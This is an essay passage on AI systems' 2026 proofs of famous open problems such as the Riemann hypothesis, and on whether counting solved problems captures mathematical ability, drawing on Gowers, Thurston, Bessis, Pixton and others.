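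However, these were different theorems, and the new model had advantages besides its ability. OpenAI gave it nearly 100 agents and chose the problem after hearing the rumour. The company says its researchers and agents did not see Buckmaster and Alpöge's work before publication, but it could not rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products had helped improve its models.

### Problems that AI had already tried

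A lack of attempts is a poor explanation for why AI had not solved the most famous problems, because people had already tried some of them with AI and failed. The best-documented attempts are on the Riemann hypothesis. It concerns the zeta function, whose zeros (the points where it equals zero) determine how evenly the prime numbers are spaced. The zeros in question all lie in a vertical strip, and the hypothesis is that they lie exactly on the line down its middle.

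| When | System | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| August | A research version of Claude, with about 60 agents | At least 67.2% of the zeros are on the line |
| From 1 September | OpenAI's new model, as part of its effort on the Clay problems | OpenAI moved agents to Navier–Stokes |
| By 6 October | The same OpenAI model | No zeros in the outer quarter of the strip |
| 20 November | Claude, with Levent Alpöge | All the zeros are on the line |

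The October result excluded an eighth of the strip on each side, where mathematicians could previously exclude only a thin, narrowing sliver. Leech and colleagues quote Calegari as calling it a very strong intermediate result that nobody had imagined proving without also proving the full hypothesis. It was not a typical three-hour result, since OpenAI says it did not come from the standard procedure.

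Six weeks later Alpöge and Claude proved the hypothesis itself in Lean, and the Lean community certified the proof as correct the next day. The proof also showed that the autumn's progress did not depend on a single company's model. But the model was not the only thing that had changed since August. Persiflage (2026), in *Initial Thoughts on RH*, considers Alpöge perhaps better than any other individual at getting AI to prove new theorems. Calegari could not tell how much of this was skill and how much was access to better models and more computing, and suspected some of both.

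The permanent offers a second comparison. In August, Astra proved a lower limit of order *n*⁴/log *n* on the size of formulas for the permanent of a table with *n* rows, which left open whether some larger power of *n* would be enough. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of VP ≠ VNP on the same day, showing that no fixed power is enough over ordinary numbers. If Astra had been able to prove this in August, OpenAI would hardly have announced the much weaker limit.

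The autumn results therefore support different explanations for different kinds of theorem. More attempts could have produced many more theorems in August, including some good ones. The most important theorems needed something the August systems lacked, probably a better model. The Riemann hypothesis may also have needed the right person and more computing.

### For and against the argument

A defender of the throughput argument can argue that events supported Gowers, who attributed the lack of a flood of new theorems in August to the systems' limited ability. Within 39 days of its appearance, a better system had produced more major results than mathematicians usually manage in years. The Riemann hypothesis also supports his judgement of the August systems. A system better than every human at every part of mathematics might still have failed to prove it, but would have been less likely to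 need another model's help a few months later.

That last inference is weaker than it looks, because no human had proved the hypothesis either. Claude's failure to prove it in August therefore does not show that it was worse than people. The later success shows that AI had considerable room for improvement, which is consistent with Gowers's conclusion but does not establish it. Better evidence comes from his own sessions with ChatGPT, in which the model kept pursuing approaches that an experienced mathematician would have dropped.

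A critic can answer that the argument used the wrong measure. If 4,000 attempts with an August model would have produced about 80 results instead of ten, the small number Gowers saw depended heavily on how much one company had decided to try, since the ability he was trying to judge would have been the same. He never set a threshold for a flood, so it is unclear whether 80 would have counted as one, but he could not have dismissed 80 results as easily as ten.

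The critic is also right that the lack of a flood of new theorems was a very poor guide to the future, since it lasted less than two months. A student who concluded from it in August that people would go on solving most of the major problems for several more years would have been badly wrong by October. Gowers did not make that mistake, so the speed of the change counts only against people who quoted him as if he had described a lasting limit.

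Gowers's view of AI's ability had changed by 17 September, nine days after the Navier–Stokes announcement. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, Gowers (2026) wrote that LLMs could now "clearly" prove interesting theorems. His research group in Cambridge had been trying to get computers to do this by studying how people find proofs, and LLMs had managed it without the group's insights. One of the main reasons for the group's work had therefore disappeared. He had always known that this might happen, but the speed surprised him.

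He called this swallowing the "bitter lesson", AI researchers' term for the repeated finding that general methods with a lot of computing beat methods built on human understanding. The lesson bears on his account of the search for proofs. In August he had suggested that models might need to learn to work more like people before they could solve deeper problems. The autumn's systems solved some very deep problems. If they needed a "nose" for progress to do so, they acquired it without anyone first working out how the human one works.

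Proving interesting theorems is only one part of mathematics, so this does not commit Gowers to the view that AI is now better across the field. The October solve rate cannot decide that question either, because the model solved only about a tenth of the problems it tried, but mathematicians had already failed to solve any of them.

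## What counting solved problems leaves out

Gowers's claim covered "all aspects of mathematics", and solving stated problems is only one of them. Since October, important solutions have arrived far faster than before, so nobody can still cite a lack of them as evidence for the claim. But it may still be true, because AI could be worse than people at posing good questions, building theories, judging what matters or explaining.

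The throughput argument has little force for these activities, because speed helps them much less than it helps a search for proofs:

| Activity | What a fast AI could produce at once | Why the benefit takes longer to appear |
|---|---|---|
| Posing questions | Thousands of new questions | People find out whether a question was good by working on it |
| Building theories | New definitions and general frameworks | Other mathematicians have to find uses for them |
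| Judging what matters | A ranking of problems or methods | A good choice shows only in how later work turns out |
| Explaining | Many versions of the same proof | People have to read them |

An AI that was better and faster than people at all four might cause no visible surge in new theorems for months or years, so one has to judge its skill at these tasks from the work itself.

### Thurston on what mathematicians produce

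The geometer and Fields Medallist William Thurston made the classic case against counting theorems in his 1994 essay *On proof and progress in mathematics*. He rejected the assumption that mathematicians make progress by proving theorems, and asked instead how they "advance human understanding of mathematics". Avigad's *Mathematical Understanding* (2026) opens with Thurston's remark that mathematicians are not trying to meet "some abstract production quota".

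One of Thurston's examples was the four-colour theorem, that four colours are enough for any map if neighbouring countries must differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken's 1976 proof was controversial because it relied on a huge computer calculation. In a passage reprinted in Ng's *On proof and progress in mathematics in the age of generative LLMs* (2026), Thurston argued that the controversy reflected people's desire to understand why the theorem was true, and had little to do with doubts about whether it was.

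If he was right, progress should be measured by how much people understand rather than by the rate of new theorems, and human understanding cannot grow at machine speed. Buckmaster and Alpöge spent about two weeks trying to understand their own machine-written proof. At that pace, one pair of experts would need 14 years to work through the 372 groups of results that OpenAI released in October, and fifty pairs would need about 15 weeks. Better explanations would shorten this, but people would still need time to read them.

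Thurston was also defending himself. According to *Mathematical Illustration* (2026), Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn had complained in 1993 that he had presented his best-known theorem with "beautiful but insufficient hints" and never fully published the proof. In their *Response to comments on “Theoretical mathematics”*, they warned that a mathematician of his extraordinary power should be careful about generalising from his own experience. Informal hints might be enough for him but not for others. Hanna and Larvor's *As Thurston Says* contrasts his essay with the views of equally distinguished mathematicians who see their work very differently, so the essay does not represent the opinion of the whole profession.

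The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a clear example of his distinction. The proof has been verified in Lean, but mathematicians are still working out a full explanation of why the hypothesis is true. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026) calls this gap an "understanding debt" and argues that nobody can apply the proof's central idea to another problem without understanding why it works. Three days after the Lean community certified the proof, Sahay, Sawin and Silberman proposed an open online collaboration to produce, among other things, a version that people can read.

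The mathematician Brian Conrad told the New York Times that it was "frankly completely outrageous" of Alpöge to release a proof he did not fully understand. Calegari disagreed on the blog Persiflage. He thinks Conrad's view dates from a time when a proof could exist only if its author understood it, and that having the proof means "the work on RH can begin".

### A profession that rewards theorems

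David Bessis, a mathematician who left academia to found a machine-learning company, writes in *The fall of the theorem economy* that his best theorem is one he never wrote up. It came to him on the morning of a conference talk in Lausanne, and he only had time to add it to his last slide as an informal remark, so no count of published results includes it.

According to Bessis, mathematicians reward theorems because understanding is hard to observe and a proof is the best objective sign of it. This worked well among people, who can rarely prove something difficult without first developing new concepts and getting used to them. If AI can find proofs in some other way, a proof becomes weaker evidence of understanding. Bessis therefore warned that mathematicians could lose their standing within a few years if proving theorems remained the only achievement that officially counted.

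Gowers's career shows how strong the incentive is. He spent about half his working time for five years editing the *Princeton Companion to Mathematics*, in which experts introduce their fields. Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, quotes him as saying that he probably wouldn't have been offered the job without his Fields Medal. Sanderson, who makes videos about mathematics, wants universities to give explanations the kind of credit they give proofs. He means explanations that show how somebody could have thought of an idea. They may start with a plausible mistake and correct it, and they introduce a definition only after the reader has seen the problem it addresses.

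Bessis's account also gives a reason to take solved problems seriously. If the profession has rewarded theorems above everything else, then AI has progressed fastest in the work where mathematicians have been most ambitious.

### What AI did besides solving problems

Some readers criticized the explanations in OpenAI's October papers. Huiberts (2026), in *This is normal bad work*, argues that anyone who proves a theorem has a duty to say which steps are new and which are well known, and to improve on poor explanations in earlier papers. She thinks OpenAI did neither. Nellore, Schmitt and colleagues (2026) found the papers hard to understand and short of citations, and in *oai-math-revised* they invited students, professors and enthusiasts to help rewrite them. But these papers are a poor test of how well a model can explain, because OpenAI published 722 of them at once and may not have put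 much effort into the writing.

AI did better when a mathematician kept asking it questions. The October release included a proof that Landau–Siegel zeros do not exist. These hypothetical zeros of functions related to the zeta function would lie very close to 1 and badly disturb the expected pattern of the primes. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that Ben Green found a simpler proof through conversations with Astra and claimed no human originality for it. Tao called it "particularly elegant". Bryce Kerr, who put together another version, generally doesn't read AI papers directly. He asks an AI for the main ideas, tries to fill in the details himself, and asks again when he gets stuck.

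Experts have also written readable proofs with AI. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) listed three new results by how well people had digested them. The first was a proof about the Euler equations that Alpöge, Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu had written for human readers with heavy use of AI.

There is much less evidence about AI's ability to pose questions. People had posed the famous problems that AI solved in the autumn, often decades earlier, so the solutions don't show whether AI could have posed the problems itself. People also continued to choose what to ask next. In *An experimental AI-math challenge*, Tao (2026) invited readers to explore the new arguments against Landau–Siegel zeros by using AI to apply them to a related classical problem. He aimed to add to human understanding, with AI as an assistant.

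Choosing questions has become harder for people too. In a report, 32 mathematicians who met at Harvard suggested that departments might accept research statements with no future plans, because research was changing so quickly.

The autumn results don't test judgement any better. AI systems ranked the 500 most important open problems, but decades of human writing about those problems probably shaped the ranking. AI also introduced new mathematical objects when a proof needed them. Whether any of these become part of a lasting theory depends on what mathematicians, or other AI systems, do with them.

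### One mathematician's record

Aaron Pixton's notes from August 2026 describe how AI affects a whole research routine. He mentions only "ChatGPT", as an example, and a "frontier LLM" that could take up to three hours to answer, so readers can't tell which versions he used.

| Task | Pixton's experience |
|---|---|
| Writing code to compute examples | Takes a fraction of the time |
| Making diagrams and formatting slides | Works well |
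| Finding relevant papers | A quick starting point, but far from infallible |
| Checking his own ideas for simple mistakes | Good |
| Explaining other people's papers | Poor |
| Solving his research problems | Not particularly useful so far |

Pixton doubts that AI speeds up his research by more than about 15%, which would mean it saves him at most about 13% of his working time. The tasks it does best never took up much of his day, and his main limit is still how well he understands the mathematics. He gets that understanding mostly by thinking about the subject himself or talking to other mathematicians.

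His complaint about the models' explanations is partly that they show poor judgement about detail. They either include too many details without showing which ones matter, or shorten the argument until it is wrong or meaningless. He also works on many open-ended questions, such as finding a good formula for some quantity, and thinks LLMs have more trouble with these than with proving or disproving a statement.

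In one case, he asked for a proof by a method he had suggested and received a four-step argument. The first step contained a useful observation he had missed. The other three relied on believable claims with sketchy or incorrect justifications, and he spent a few days on them before finding a better argument himself.

Pixton wrote his notes before the autumn's models came out, and those models might well solve more of his problems. But even a much better problem-solver would save him little time unless it also helped him understand the answers.

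### Why people count solved problems anyway

The best defence of counting is that people can check a solution. Sanderson concedes that a proof is either valid or not, whereas "there will never be Lean for motivated explanations". If a company claimed that its model had excellent mathematical taste, nobody could easily prove it wrong.

Mathematicians also judge many theories by the problems they solve. Class field theory, for example, provided tools needed to disprove the unit-distance conjecture. If the hardest problems require new theories, a system that solves them must be able to build theories, so theory-building needs no separate test.

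The autumn results weaken that last step. One example is OpenAI's October proof of the "quasi-Riemann hypothesis", which concerns the zeros of the zeta function. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), mathematicians had long expected a proof to need new concepts, but this one connected old ones. Solving a very hard problem therefore does not always show that the solver can build theories.

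This result also suggests that AI can get further without new theories than many people thought, so a weakness at developing them may do less to slow its output. But the model's proof relied partly on techniques that Maksym Radziwiłł and Alexander Dunn had pioneered, and counting it as one problem solved by AI leaves out their contribution.

### Gowers's cap-set test

Gowers would see a sign of wider ability in a single proof if, like the 2016 solution of the cap-set problem, it used a surprising method that seemed natural in hindsight and that others took up. Gowers also mentions that the solution gave a limit on the size of a cap set far lower than the previous upper limits. In *n* dimensions, the previous limits grew almost as fast as 3^*n*, the number of points in the whole grid, while the new one grew only like 2.756^*n*.

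The quasi-Riemann result surpassed earlier ones just as clearly. Radziwiłł called its implications "staggering", because most consequences of the full Riemann hypothesis already follow from it. Its method is less original. Dunn described the proof as "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas", and Leech and colleagues tentatively rated its originality as "nothing much". They note that it contains a new sieve, a tool for counting numbers that avoid certain factors, but the paper presents its contribution as making two existing methods work together.

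Other people and systems took up the result quickly. A follow-up paper had appeared by 10 October, and four other papers in OpenAI's release cited the result. However, a paper can use a theorem without using the method behind it, and Gowers was interested in the method.

The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture has a stronger claim to originality. Dana Moshkovitz texted her husband, Scott Aaronson, that it used "a completely new bizarre code". A code here is a way of writing information with enough repetition that a few random checks can detect errors. In the messages Aaronson published, she also called the construction "alien craziness" and said the paper was impossible to read without AI help, but she thought there might be a proof based on a more natural code.

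So this proof seems novel but, so far, not natural. That assessment could change, because Moshkovitz was giving her first impressions the evening after the release. Gowers had noticed that experts often find AI proofs less original on closer inspection, and they may also find them more natural. Aaronson has no doubt that mathematicians will find further uses for the new ideas in the October papers once they understand them.

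The proof about Landau–Siegel zeros prompted the most visible follow-up work. Within five weeks, several people had posted simpler versions, most of them made with AI. Kevin Barreto's is only three pages long, because he tried to use more elementary classical tools. The original idea may still be deep, even though experts had missed a short proof with familiar methods. The cap-set solution was also only a few pages long, and Gowers wants a method that looks natural afterwards. But the follow-up work mainly produced better proofs of the same theorem, so evidence that the method solves other problems is missing.

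Originality is hard to judge, even for an expert on the problem. As far as Rajagopal could tell, the key idea in ChatGPT's May result was "completely original", according to The Decoder. In his post about that result, Gowers observed that clever AI arguments often turn out to have precedents, but that much good human mathematics also combines existing ideas. OpenAI's descriptions of its model's reasoning may not help much. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen called the description for the August result, which is in his field, "interesting but opaque".

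On the judgements published so far, none of these three results clearly passes the whole test. This is only weak evidence against AI, because very few human proofs would pass either. The example Gowers chose was ten years old. The proof of the full Riemann hypothesis may be a better candidate, but until mathematicians understand it, nobody can say whether its method is natural or what else the method can do.
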